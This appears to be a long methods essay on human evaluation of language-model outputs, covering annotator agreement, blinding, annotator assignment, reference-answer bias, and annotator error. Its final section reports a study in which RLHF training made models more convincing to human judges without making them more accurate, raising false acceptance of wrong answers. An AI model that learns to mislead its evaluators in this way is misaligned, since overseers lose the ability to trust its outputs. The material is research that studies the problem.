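Another reason to collect three verdicts is to let the majority outvote mistakes, but this removes little of the bias when annotators often accept incorrect outputs. In the earlier example, annotators wrongly accepted 30% of incorrect outputs, and the observed acceptance ratio was 54% instead of 40%. If three such annotators made their mistakes independently, the majority would still accept 52% of all outputs.

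A majority label is even less useful when annotators make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues found that the combined labels of 32 language models matched the distribution of human labels only about as well as two to four independent human labels would, partly because the models tended to err in the same direction. A majority label also hides how divided the annotators were. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives an example of two comments that both count as toxic, although raters agree much more about one of them.

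For an acceptance ratio, a sensible compromise is to divide the outputs among several people, with one person judging each output, and have a second person judge a random subset. If two people judged each of 100 outputs and agreed on 84% of them, the standard error would be 3.7 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious problem.

### Repeating an evaluation

Agreement within a study probably understates how much its results would change if another team did the annotation. Annotators on the same team share instructions and can ask the same people for clarification, while another team has to rely on what the first one published.

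ReproHum, a project in which many laboratories rerun earlier human evaluations of language systems, ran into this problem before its experiments began. Anya Belz and colleagues, who lead the project, reviewed five years of papers for *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023) and estimated that other researchers could repeat only 5% of human evaluations from public information, or about 20% with the authors' help. When researchers did repeat an evaluation, the scores and conclusions often differed from the originals. Pandita and colleagues find this unsurprising, given how much annotators disagree.

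Another paper from the project, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describes the search for suitable experiments. Only 13% of the papers considered had enough obtainable information and no serious practical barrier to repetition. All but one of the experiments the team selected turned out to have flaws that made it doubtful whether they were worth repeating. The team decided instead to standardise each experiment first and have two laboratories run the new version.

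Most evaluations in these reviews concerned older systems and often used graded ratings, so the percentages may not apply to recent acceptance studies. The obstacles are similar, though. The *MUFFIN* paper, for instance, omits the model's size and the rules for borderline cases.

A repeat can also produce a different ratio without having failed. With fresh samples of 200 outputs, two ratios near one half can differ by almost 10 points through chance alone, so a repeat that gets 48% after an original 56% does not show that anything went wrong.

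Judging the original outputs again is a much more sensitive test of the annotators. With 84% agreement on 200 outputs, the old and new verdicts would differ on 32. If those disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the two acceptance ratios would usually be within 6 points of each other, and a larger gap would suggest that one team had been stricter. Other researchers can run this test only if the original team publishes its outputs and individual verdicts.

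## Blinding and the assignment of outputs to annotators

Blinding prevents a model's reputation from influencing how annotators judge its outputs. It does not correct for some annotators being stricter than others, which can also distort a comparison when different people judge different models.

### Labels that name a person or a machine

Most experiments on how knowing a text's source affects people's judgements compare human with machine authorship. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to choose between a human-written text and a language model's version, and collected 16,200 judgements. Some workers saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones and some saw swapped ones. The texts were the same, so a change in preference must come from the labels.

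*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used the same three conditions with 556 people. The human-written texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells an incident on a bus in many different styles. Participants saw Queneau's version and one by GPT-4, and chose the better match for a given style, such as Cockney. The table gives the share of choices that went to Queneau's version.

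| Texts | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrased encyclopedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| Passages in a literary style | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% |

Swapping the labels moved preferences by 32 to 37 percentage points in the three tasks set by Zhu and colleagues, but by only 14 points in Haverals and Martin's literary task. Haverals and Martin report a Cohen's h of 0.28, and the same calculation gives 0.65 to 0.78 for the other three tasks. Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The smaller effect may not be due only to distrust of machines, because the human label named a famous author. A follow-up with neutral labels gave similar results, but it used language models as judges.

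These raters were choosing between texts of similar quality, so a label could easily decide their choice. Labels have less influence when the texts differ more. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated the quality of written advice. They preferred the machine's advice by 0.53 standard deviations whatever its label, and advice labelled as human by 0.26, so the label had about half the effect of the actual author.

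A label may also affect correct and incorrect answers differently. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) describes an experiment in which 100 participants rated medical answers with randomly assigned source labels. Attributing an accurate AI answer to a doctor made people trust it more, but the label had no detectable effect on inaccurate answers. If acceptance verdicts work the same way, a good reputation would mostly lower a model's false rejection rate. But with only 100 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on inaccurate answers.

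Experience with AI doesn't seem to make people much less susceptible to source labels. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants who judged fallacies in comments were swayed by these labels even though they were familiar with AI systems. So there is little reason to exempt expert annotators from blinding.

### Labels that name a model

Annotators who evaluate several models know that a machine wrote every output, but they may favour a particular model. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, come closest to testing this. Each of their 162 participants worked with one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a page that introduced it. The page described the real model for a third of the participants, and a stronger or weaker model from the same family for the rest.

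People who had read about a stronger model rated the intelligence of the model they were about to use at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a weaker one. The gap narrowed over three tasks but didn't close. The description didn't affect the quality of the work people produced with the model, which depended only on the model's real ability.

This is good evidence that a name and a description can change someone's general opinion of a model, but weaker evidence about acceptance ratios, because participants rated the model as a whole and not its individual outputs. The page also listed scores for reasoning and creativity, which are a stronger hint than a name alone.

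Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested the effect of real model names on language models acting as judges, but not on people, because they thought people were unlikely to be affected. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, also used models as judges, and found that the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text. Such effects probably differ in size for people. In the literary experiment, labels moved model judges' choices by 34 points, about two and a half times as much as they moved humans' choices.

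Even a small effect would matter. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 outputs are borderline, and the annotator accepts five of them only because the model has a respected name. The acceptance ratio rises by 5 points, almost as much as the MUFFIN-tuned model's lead on SuperNI-Test. Hiding the names takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even though there is little direct evidence of the effect.

### Order and other people's opinions

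Koo and colleagues did test people for two other influences, with 75 crowd workers in each experiment. Groups of three workers saw 15 pairs of answers to a question, and then saw each pair again with one thing changed. They chose the better answer each time.

In the order experiment, workers judged each pair of answers twice, with the positions swapped the second time. A worker with a firm preference would pick the same answer both times. Someone guessing would pick the first position both times for 25% of pairs, and the second position both times for another 25%. Workers chose the same position both times for 20% of pairs, but that figure covers only the position with the worse result. Counting both positions, they contradicted themselves on between 20% and 40% of pairs. That is a lot of inconsistency, but it isn't clear evidence that people favour one side of the screen, because near-ties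 would produce the same pattern.

To test for a bandwagon effect, the researchers gave workers an invented statistic that 85% of people preferred one of the two answers, then attached it to the other answer when they showed the pair again. The workers followed the statistic for 47% of pairs, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. However, when the researchers used an irrelevant remark instead, such as that one system likes to eat oranges and apples, the figure was 35%. Some of the 47% therefore probably reflects inattention or indecision, and the 12-point difference is a more cautious estimate of how often workers deferred to the majority.

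Annotators should therefore not see other people's verdicts or leaderboard positions. A hint attached to every output does less damage to a comparison between models. METR told its maintainers that all the patches had passed automated tests, which may have raised acceptance ratios generally but gave no model an obvious advantage.

### What annotators can still recognise

Hiding a model's name from annotators leaves its style visible, so they may still recognise its output. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists read unlabelled answers from a therapist and a language model, and correctly identified the source of both kinds about 45% to 60% of the time, well above chance. Participants in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used limited vocabulary, uniform sentence lengths, punctuation and bullet lists to guess which text was machine-written,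 but they weren't very sure of their guesses.

Blinding worked better in a study by Zhu and colleagues. On two of the three kinds of text, workers did no better than chance at guessing whether a person or a model had written it, perhaps partly because the researchers had asked the models to match the length of the human versions. The workers' guesses were still statistically related to their preferences, and even a wrong guess can bias a verdict.

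Telling one model from another is harder than telling a model from a person, but some models' outputs are recognisable. LongForm, one of the training datasets compared in *MUFFIN*, trains a model to write long texts, so a volunteer who knew the dataset could have guessed that a rambling answer to a multiple-choice question came from the model trained on it. A stock refusal phrase may be just as recognisable.

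An annotator can also favour a style without linking it to a model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that eight language models, judging medical answers, favoured their own answers even when the models' names were hidden. Showing the names reduced this preference by only about 8%. The most likely explanation is that the judges were responding to style or formatting. A person who likes bulleted lists will likewise favour answers that use them.

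Evaluators can check how well blinding worked by asking annotators, after they have finished, to guess which model produced the outputs. It is better not to ask earlier, as Zhu and colleagues did, because the question draws attention to the source. Stripping out formatting would remove some clues, but it would also change the output and could hide a failure to follow the instruction.

### When different people judge different models

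Annotators apply their own standards even when blinding is perfect. Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 instances correctly, and a different person judges each model. Both annotators accept 95% of the correct outputs, but one accepts 10% of the wrong outputs and the other accepts 20%.

| | Model A, stricter annotator | Model B, more lenient annotator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct outputs accepted | 38 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
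| Wrong outputs accepted | 6 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Acceptance ratio | 44% | 50% |

The two models are equally good, but Model B appears to be 6 points better, which is also the MUFFIN-tuned model's lead on SuperNI-Test. Judging more outputs makes this worse, because the standard error shrinks while the false gap remains. With 1,100 outputs per model, the gap would usually be statistically significant.

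*MUFFIN* assigned its models to volunteers at random. This stops researchers from assigning their own model to the most lenient volunteer, but it doesn't make the volunteers equally strict. If four volunteers judged two models each and the fifth judged one, any two given models had only a one-in-nine chance of being judged by the same volunteer.

Lou and colleagues don't say in *MUFFIN* whether they reassigned the volunteers between benchmarks, which matters for the overall result. Suppose, as before, that volunteers' acceptance rates typically differ from the average by 5 points. If each model kept the same volunteer throughout, differences in strictness would typically shift the gap between two models by about 7 points, close to the MUFFIN-tuned model's lead of 7.4. If the volunteers were randomly reassigned for each benchmark, some of these differences would cancel out, and the typical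 shift would be about 3.5 points.

The study's separate check of its training data is somewhat reassuring, though it involved only two graduate students doing a different task. They judged similar proportions to be correct and agreed on 83.3% of their answers.

### Having every annotator judge every model

The most direct solution is to give one person all the models' outputs for an instance. In the example above, each annotator would judge half of the instances for both models. The stricter annotator would accept about 44% of each model's outputs and the more lenient one about 50%, so the false gap between the models would disappear.

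Having each annotator judge every model needn't require more judgments. *MUFFIN*'s five volunteers could each have taken 40 instances from every benchmark and judged all nine models on them. Each would then have judged 1,440 outputs, fewer than the 1,600 that a volunteer with two models had to read.

Riley and colleagues simulated repeated studies and found that results were far more stable when the same person judged every system's translation of a document than when assignment was unrestricted. For English to German, stability roughly doubled. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) assigned translations the same way to reduce rater bias.

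The drawback is that an annotator's verdict on one answer can be affected by the other answers to the same instruction. A mediocre output may look worse beside an excellent one, and an annotator who has read five answers to an exam question may have worked out the solution, or accepted a persuasive mistake, before reading the sixth.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects by showing professional translators one to four Japanese translations at once. The translators marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. Similarity between the translations and their position on the screen made almost no difference.

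With three translations on the screen, the time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. A fourth translation brought no further improvement in either.

The change in absolute scores is more worrying for anyone measuring an acceptance ratio. Averaged over the ten systems, scores were 72.9 with one translation on the screen, 79.7 with two, and about 77 with three or four. Every system scored higher when its translation was shown alongside others. Each annotator saw a given document in only one layout, so differences between annotators may account for part of the increase. Still, a change that leaves the ranking largely intact could move many borderline outputs across the acceptance threshold.

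Comparing outputs can also be tiring. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, found that rating eight texts one at a time took 26 minutes on average, while comparing every pair took 61. Three of the five people interviewed about the pairwise method found it tedious or exhausting, and some started skimming. This is consistent with the time savings in translation, because comparing every pair requires reading each text seven times, whereas the translators scored each one once.

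Evaluators can reduce direct comparison by showing one output at a time and spacing out the answers to each instruction. But they would lose most of the time savings, because the annotator would have to reread the instruction for each answer.

### Mixing and rotating the outputs

A simpler approach is to shuffle all the models' outputs together and assign them to annotators at random, so that each model gets a mixture of strict and lenient annotators. With the same 5-point spread in strictness, the extra error falls to about 0.35 points when each of 200 outputs goes to a randomly chosen annotator. Shuffling also prevents annotators from reading hundreds of outputs from one model in a row and forming a general opinion of it.

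Under random assignment, different people will often judge two models' answers to the same instance. At 84% agreement, their verdicts would often differ even if the answers were identical, and those extra disagreements weaken a paired test. Random assignment was also the least stable arrangement in simulations by Riley and colleagues. They compared repeated studies of the same documents, so most of the possible variation came from differences between raters.

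A balanced rotation leaves less to chance. With three annotators, three models and three equal blocks of instances, it looks like this:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| Annotator 2 | Model B | Model C | Model A |
| Annotator 3 | Model C | Model A | Model B |

Each annotator judges every model equally often and never sees two answers to the same instruction, so direct comparison can't affect their judgments. However, this design takes more planning, its schedule breaks down if someone leaves, and the paired test loses some of its power. The rotation also can't correct for a person who is strict only about certain subjects, since that person judges different models on different instances. Riley and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which each rater judged equal numbers of outputs from every system but not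 necessarily for the same documents. It was much more stable than unrestricted assignment, though generally less stable than having one person judge every system's version of a document.

### Correcting for strictness afterwards

If each annotator must judge outputs from only one or two models, perhaps because the work needs specialist knowledge, all of them can also judge a shared calibration set. Differences between their acceptance ratios on this set show who is stricter. With five annotators and 100 shared outputs, this takes 500 verdicts, and the estimates are still rough. If two annotators disagree on 16 of the 100 outputs, the standard error of the difference between their ratios is 4 points, which is large compared with a gap of 6 points.

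The two annotators in the earlier example treat correct outputs identically, so they differ by 6 points when 60% of the outputs are wrong but by only 2 points when 20% are wrong. A calibration set made up mostly of correct answers would therefore hide most of the difference between them. It would be better to include plenty of wrong answers and have an expert label every output, so that the evaluator can estimate each person's two error rates separately.

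A regression can estimate annotators' strictness from the main verdicts, without a separate set. A simple version is

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = model effect + annotator effect

where *P* is the probability that a given annotator accepts an output from a given model. It costs no extra annotation, but it works only if the annotators' assignments overlap. If each person judges one model, the regression can't tell a good model from a lenient judge. If each judges two models that nobody else sees, it can compare the models within each pair but not across pairs.

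The regression also assumes that an annotator's strictness has the same effect on every model. That isn't true of the two annotators in the example, who would differ by 6 points on a model that is right 40% of the time and by 1 point on a model that is right 90% of the time. The logarithmic scale reduces this discrepancy but doesn't remove it, so the correction would be too large for some models and too small for others.

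*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a simpler adjustment that organisers of translation competitions have used. They standardise each rater's scores, usually by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the standard deviation. Riley and colleagues recommend this only weakly, because it helped most in studies that had assigned the work badly. It doesn't work if each annotator judged a single model, because subtracting the annotator's average would also remove the model's acceptance ratio, leaving every model with a score of zero.

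## What happens when annotators see a reference answer

*MUFFIN* withheld the reference answers from its volunteers to avoid biasing them. It is unclear how often a reference makes annotators reject a correct but different answer. Most of the direct evidence comes from machine translation, where annotators often see a human translation instead of the original text, so they can judge the output without knowing the source language.

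### Four references for the same translations

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had 25 people rate the same 100 machine translations from Chinese into English. Five knew both languages and saw the Chinese original. The other 20 saw a human translation and rated how much of its meaning the output expressed, from 1 ("None") to 5 ("All"). These 20 worked in four groups of five, and each group's reference translations came from a different team of professionals.

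The groups' average ratings were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74, although the outputs were identical. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.197 for pairs of people who shared a reference, 0.163 for pairs with different references, and 0.190 for pairs who saw the original. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases annotators. They illustrate this with the output "But all this is beyond the control of you":

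| Reference shown | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 |
| However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 |
| However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 |
| But you can't choose that. | 2.8 |

The first reference is almost the same sentence as the output, and it got the highest rating. But some of the low ratings are fair. The output, "Not everything is up to you", makes a weaker claim than the reference "all this is beyond your control", so a careful annotator should say that it expresses only part of that reference's meaning. Part of the problem is that people were asked to compare two English sentences, and their answers were then used to measure translation quality.

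The study probably also overstates how large the effect usually is, because Fomicheva and Specia chose the 100 sentences whose outputs varied most in their similarity to the four references.

### A reanalysis and a second experiment

In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the data and rejected the conclusion. The resampling code behind the original confidence intervals drew too few samples, made them too small and reported too narrow a range of the results. After Ma and colleagues corrected these errors, the intervals for shared and different references overlapped. The overlap doesn't prove that the two kappas are equal, but the gap between them is no longer good evidence of bias.

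Ma and colleagues also argued that the differences between the groups' averages could simply reflect differences between people. The group averages spanned 0.76 points, while the averages of five individuals who shared a reference spanned as much as 0.97.

This second argument is weaker, because averaging over five people should cancel out much of the difference in their strictness. Within the four groups, individual averages spanned 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.34 between people. The average of a group of five should then have a standard deviation of about 0.15, and four such averages would typically span about 0.3 points. By this rough calculation, a span as large as 0.76 would occur by chance in only one or two experiments out of 100. The choice of reference therefore probably shifted the average rating, though this could reflect real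 differences in meaning between the references rather than bias.

Ma and colleagues then ran a better experiment, in which professional translators corrected each machine translation while looking only at the original text and the output. A corrected version differs from the output only where the translator found something wrong, so comparing the two shouldn't penalise an output for legitimate differences in wording. Crowd workers rated each output at least 15 times against an ordinary reference and at least 15 times against the corrected version.

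Good translations that scored well against the corrected version almost never scored badly against the ordinary reference, as some would have if the reference had biased people. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for 100 Chinese-English translations and 0.854 for 70 English-Spanish ones. People evidently allow for differences in wording far better than a string comparison does. BLEU, an automatic score based on shared word sequences, correlated with the ratings against the corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588.

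Each set contained one clear exception. In the Chinese-English set, a good translation scored badly because the reference was wrong. In the other set, the machine translated "a straightforward man" as "un hombre sencillo" (a simple or unassuming man), while the reference was "un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both translations are correct, but they don't mean the same thing, so the workers gave the output a low score.

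The experiment is good evidence that a reference seldom changes which outputs people consider better. It's weaker evidence about acceptance ratios, which also depend on the level of the scores. A correlation would be just as high if the ordinary reference had made everyone 10 points stricter. The researchers also standardised each worker's scores, which removes differences in level, and averaged 15 or more ratings per output, whereas an acceptance ratio often uses only one rating per output.

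A modest bias would still matter if one model's outputs resembled the references more than another's, perhaps because its training data came from the same collection. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and annotators reject 5% of the correct outputs that resemble the reference but 25% of those that don't. Suppose also that 80% of one model's correct outputs resemble the reference and only 40% of the other's do. Ignoring false acceptances, annotators would accept 54.6% of the first model's outputs and 49.8% of the second's, a gap of nearly 5 points even though the models are equally accurate.

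### Later comparisons

Researchers still disagree about what these two studies established. *REBEAL* (2026), a paper on reference bias in translation scores, cites Ma and colleagues as adding to the evidence for the bias, although they found no significant evidence of it. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* advises evaluators to have bilingual people judge translations against the original text, which avoids the question of reference bias.

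The two methods seem to rank translation systems similarly. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) had professional translators assess English-German systems both ways, and the results correlated at 0.90. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be much lower.

The result was very different for summaries. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri et al., 2022) compared ratings based on the article alone with ratings based on overlap with a reference summary, and found a correlation near zero. But one group of annotators judged whether a summary covered what was important in the article, and the other judged whether it contained the facts that the reference's writer had chosen, so this isn't a clean test of bias.

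Neither the ratings made with a reference nor those made without one measured quality well. GSum, a fairly strong system at the time, included only 44% of the facts in the reference summaries on average, so an annotator who required a close match would have rejected most of its output. Without a reference, annotators largely replaced that arbitrary standard with their own tastes. Their ratings closely tracked how much people liked a summary when they hadn't seen the article, and people generally liked longer summaries.

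Comparable experiments on question answering or general instructions are hard to find. The evidence for these tasks is mostly about how well annotators agree when they have a reference answer, and about language models acting as judges.

### The case for showing the reference

Agreement is highest on factual questions with a carefully checked answer key. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 827 questions in Arabic, each answered by 17 models. Two annotators checked the 14,059 answers for hallucinations (false or unsupported claims presented as fact), using verified answers and supporting evidence. Cohen's kappa was between 0.94 and 0.977 for every model. No comparison group worked without the key, so the study doesn't show how much of this agreement came from the key rather than the questions.

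A reference can help annotators notice a false assumption in a question. One question asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model answered 1945. An annotator who looked up when he graduated would find 1945 and might accept the answer. According to the reference, he graduated that year from the University of Damascus, so the model had missed the false assumption, and the annotators labelled its answer a hallucination. The reference helps only annotators who read it carefully, because someone who just checked whether the years matched would also have accepted the answer.

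In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how reference answers affect language models acting as judges. They collected 1,752 pairs of responses to instructions of 11 types, and four people said which response in each pair they preferred. Language models then judged the same pairs, with and without a human-written reference answer. The human annotators never saw these references, so a model's agreement with the annotators couldn't rise just because both had followed the same reference.

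GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 59.4% to 62.6%, and two other judges improved by less than 2 points. The smallest judge got worse, perhaps because it couldn't use the extra text properly. All four models are now obsolete. The table shows how often the best judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, agreed with people on some types of task, and how often people agreed with one another.

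| Task | Judge without reference | Judge with reference | People with one another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8% | 73.0% | 71.9% |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8% | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Creative and other writing | 64.1% | 70.3% | 66.3% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Questions without a supplied text | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.5% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% | 71.0% |
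| All 11 types | 66.2% | 67.9% | 67.0% |

References helped most when the answer was in the supplied text or data, and hurt a little in brainstorming, where there are many good answers. Writing and fact checking don't fit this pattern. Each type had only about 160 pairs on average, so some of these differences are probably noise.

Lyu and colleagues also asked the judges to compare model responses directly with the human ones, and all the judges strongly preferred the models' responses. So the human text was more useful as background than as a competing answer. It also helped the judges more than a reference written by GPT-4 Turbo did.

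A reference can also make up for a judge's missing knowledge. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models given the correct answer could judge responses to questions they had themselves answered wrong. The same should be true of a person judging answers to an exam question outside their field.

### When the reference is wrong

Annotators who trust a faulty reference will reject correct outputs, and they will agree with one another when they do. Suppose 5% of the references are wrong and everyone follows them. If a model is right 98% of the time, annotators will reject about 4.9% of its outputs because of faulty references and 2% because of its own mistakes, so the references cause about 70% of the rejections. For a model that is right 40% of the time, they cause only about 3%. References that were accurate enough for judging older models may therefore be too unreliable for recent ones.

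Two versions of a reference can give different results even when neither is plainly wrong. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, studied a six-language dataset in which people had marked names, phone numbers and other personal information. In a sample that experts relabelled from scratch, the official reference differed from the experts' version on 22% of the texts. Many disagreements in the dataset were about where an item begins or ends, such as whether a title is part of a name.

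Kulshreshtha and colleagues then used an automatic measure, which runs from 0 to 100, to score two annotators' work against both the official reference and the experts' version. One annotator scored 91.6 against the official reference and 86.7 against the experts' version, while the other's score fell only from 88.8 to 86.8. The official reference favored the first annotator because it was partly a copy of their own work. When the two had disagreed and nobody had settled the disagreement, the software had nearly always kept the first annotator's labels. Although the scoring here was automatic, a person who followed the official reference when judging outputs would have favored the first annotator too.

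References can also be poor answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, mixed the datasets' reference texts with outputs from four models and had crowd workers rate them all from 1 to 5. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Workers who had first checked the texts for specific errors gave the references the lowest overall score, 3.50, just behind a model at 3.51. Those who rated only overall quality gave them 3.62, third out of five. The paper reports that the references got the lowest overall scores, but this is true only of the first group.

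The workers also marked factual errors in 8.3% of the references, a higher rate than for any model. With 180 texts per source, that is about 15 references, compared with 12 or 13 outputs from the worst model, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that these references were no better than the outputs of models from 2023, which is a good reason not to treat them as the standard for a summary or a product description.

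Hosking and colleagues could discover this only because the workers judged the references as ordinary outputs. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that human text can't be a candidate if annotators are using it as the standard. Evaluators who plan to show references can check them first by mixing some, unlabelled, with the models' outputs. If annotators reject one reference in ten, the evaluators should look at those instances before the main study.

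### One right answer or many

The *Self-Instruct* rating sheet with the "two things are infinite" quotation shows how people use a reference when the task is in between. Beside every response, annotators see the target answer, "The universe and human stupidity; and I'm not sure about the universe", with a note attributing it to Einstein.

None of the six responses on the sheet matches the target word for word, but the evaluator gave two of them an A and three a B, and rejected only the one that became repetitive. One of the A's ended with "I'm not sure about the former", which keeps the joke but changes the wording. So seeing the target didn't make this evaluator require an exact match. It probably helped with the B's, because someone who only half remembered the quotation might not have noticed that its second half was missing. It didn't make the A's and B's fully consistent, though.

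Even on factual questions, annotators need a rule for using the reference. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), an answer counts as correct if it contains one of the reference answers, and the annotator doesn't have to check additional claims unless they are absurd. For one of the datasets described by Alansari and colleagues, a single wrong date or citation was enough to fail an answer whose main conclusion was right. An answer that names the right author of a book but adds the wrong year of publication would pass under the first rule and fail under the second, even if both sets of annotators had the same reference.

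People who see the same reference answer can still have very different standards for longer answers. In *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), annotators with a reference answer used a scale from 1 to 10 to score a system's answers to 191 questions about books. The two most lenient annotators gave an average of 7.7, and a panel from a university English department gave 4.7. The lenient annotators and the panel ranked the answers in a similar order, but differed in how much they deducted for wrong or missing parts. If 6 were the lowest acceptable score, the lenient annotators would probably accept most of the answers and the panel would reject most.

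There is therefore a strong case for showing annotators the reference when a question has one checkable answer, as long as someone has verified the reference. For brainstorming, advice or creative writing, a single reference is mainly an example of a good response, and annotators could easily mistake it for a list of requirements. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a reference translation as supporting evidence and the original text as the main standard. For tasks other than translation, the equivalent is to tell annotators that the reference is one acceptable response and that they should judge the output against the instruction. This is easy to do, though it may not stop people from looking for a match.

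### Showing the reference after a first verdict

A natural compromise is to have annotators record a verdict before seeing the reference, then show them the reference and let them revise their verdict. This preserves a judgment the reference didn't influence while still letting annotators use the information it contains.

*AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about collections of workplace documents, used a similar procedure to check its reference answers. Graduate researchers answered 40 questions without seeing the reference answers and got 33 right. They then worked through all 40 again with the reference reasoning in front of them and confirmed every reference answer, including the seven they had missed. This is more convincing than asking whether the reference answers looked right, because the researchers had to derive each one again. But a sample of 40 is small, and even a perfect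 result is compatible with errors in up to about 7% of the reference answers.

The changed verdicts are the most informative part of an acceptance study. If an annotator accepts an output and then rejects it after seeing the reference, the reference may have exposed a mistake, or the annotator may have deferred to a different but equally good answer. To find out which, an expert could review only the outputs whose verdicts changed, which would take much less work than reviewing them all. Some people will keep their first verdict out of pride or to save effort, so the number of changes may understate how useful the reference was.

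Once annotators have seen the reference answer to an instruction, they can't judge another model's answer to it without the reference influencing them. They therefore need to record their first verdicts on all the models' answers to that instruction before they see the reference.

When human verdicts are meant to check an automatic score, it is better not to show annotators the reference at all. If the program and the annotators rely on the same reference, they will agree even where it is wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) withheld the reference information from its two annotators for this reason. Even so, they agreed on only 65% of cases when judging whether an AI agent had complied with a policy. After a meeting to clarify the criterion, they agreed on 74%, but Cohen's kappa stayed at 0.306 because both had become more lenient.

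A direct test of reference bias in acceptance ratios would require fairly little annotation. Two annotators would judge the same outputs, each seeing the reference for a different half, so that a difference in strictness between them wouldn't look like an effect of the reference. As in the earlier calculation for paired verdicts, about 325 outputs (650 verdicts) would usually be enough to detect a 6-point shift if the two verdicts differed on 15% of the outputs. Testing factual questions and open-ended instructions separately would take twice as many outputs.

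## How often annotators without an answer key are wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people without an answer key misjudge a model's answers to reading questions and its computer programs, both of which the researchers could check for correctness. Annotators accepted many wrong outputs. In both reading setups, the share of wrong answers they accepted differed by more than 20 percentage points between two versions of a model that were about equally accurate.

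### One model before and after training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of outputs, train a separate reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to get high predicted ratings. People can only reward what looks right to them, so the training may make outputs more convincing without making them more accurate. Wen and colleagues tested for this by comparing the same models before and after RLHF.

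The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers cut each question's four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit. The programming problems came from APPS, where problems have an average of 34 automatic tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

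For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the general one on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the annotators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

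The reading annotators were 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups had passed a trial round that removed careless candidates, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

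The researchers sampled 250 questions per task. Annotators didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and no annotator saw the same question twice. They stated how confident they were that the output was correct. Anything above 50% counted as acceptance, so "not sure" counted as rejection.

| Task and training signal | Change in acceptance ratio | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
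| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

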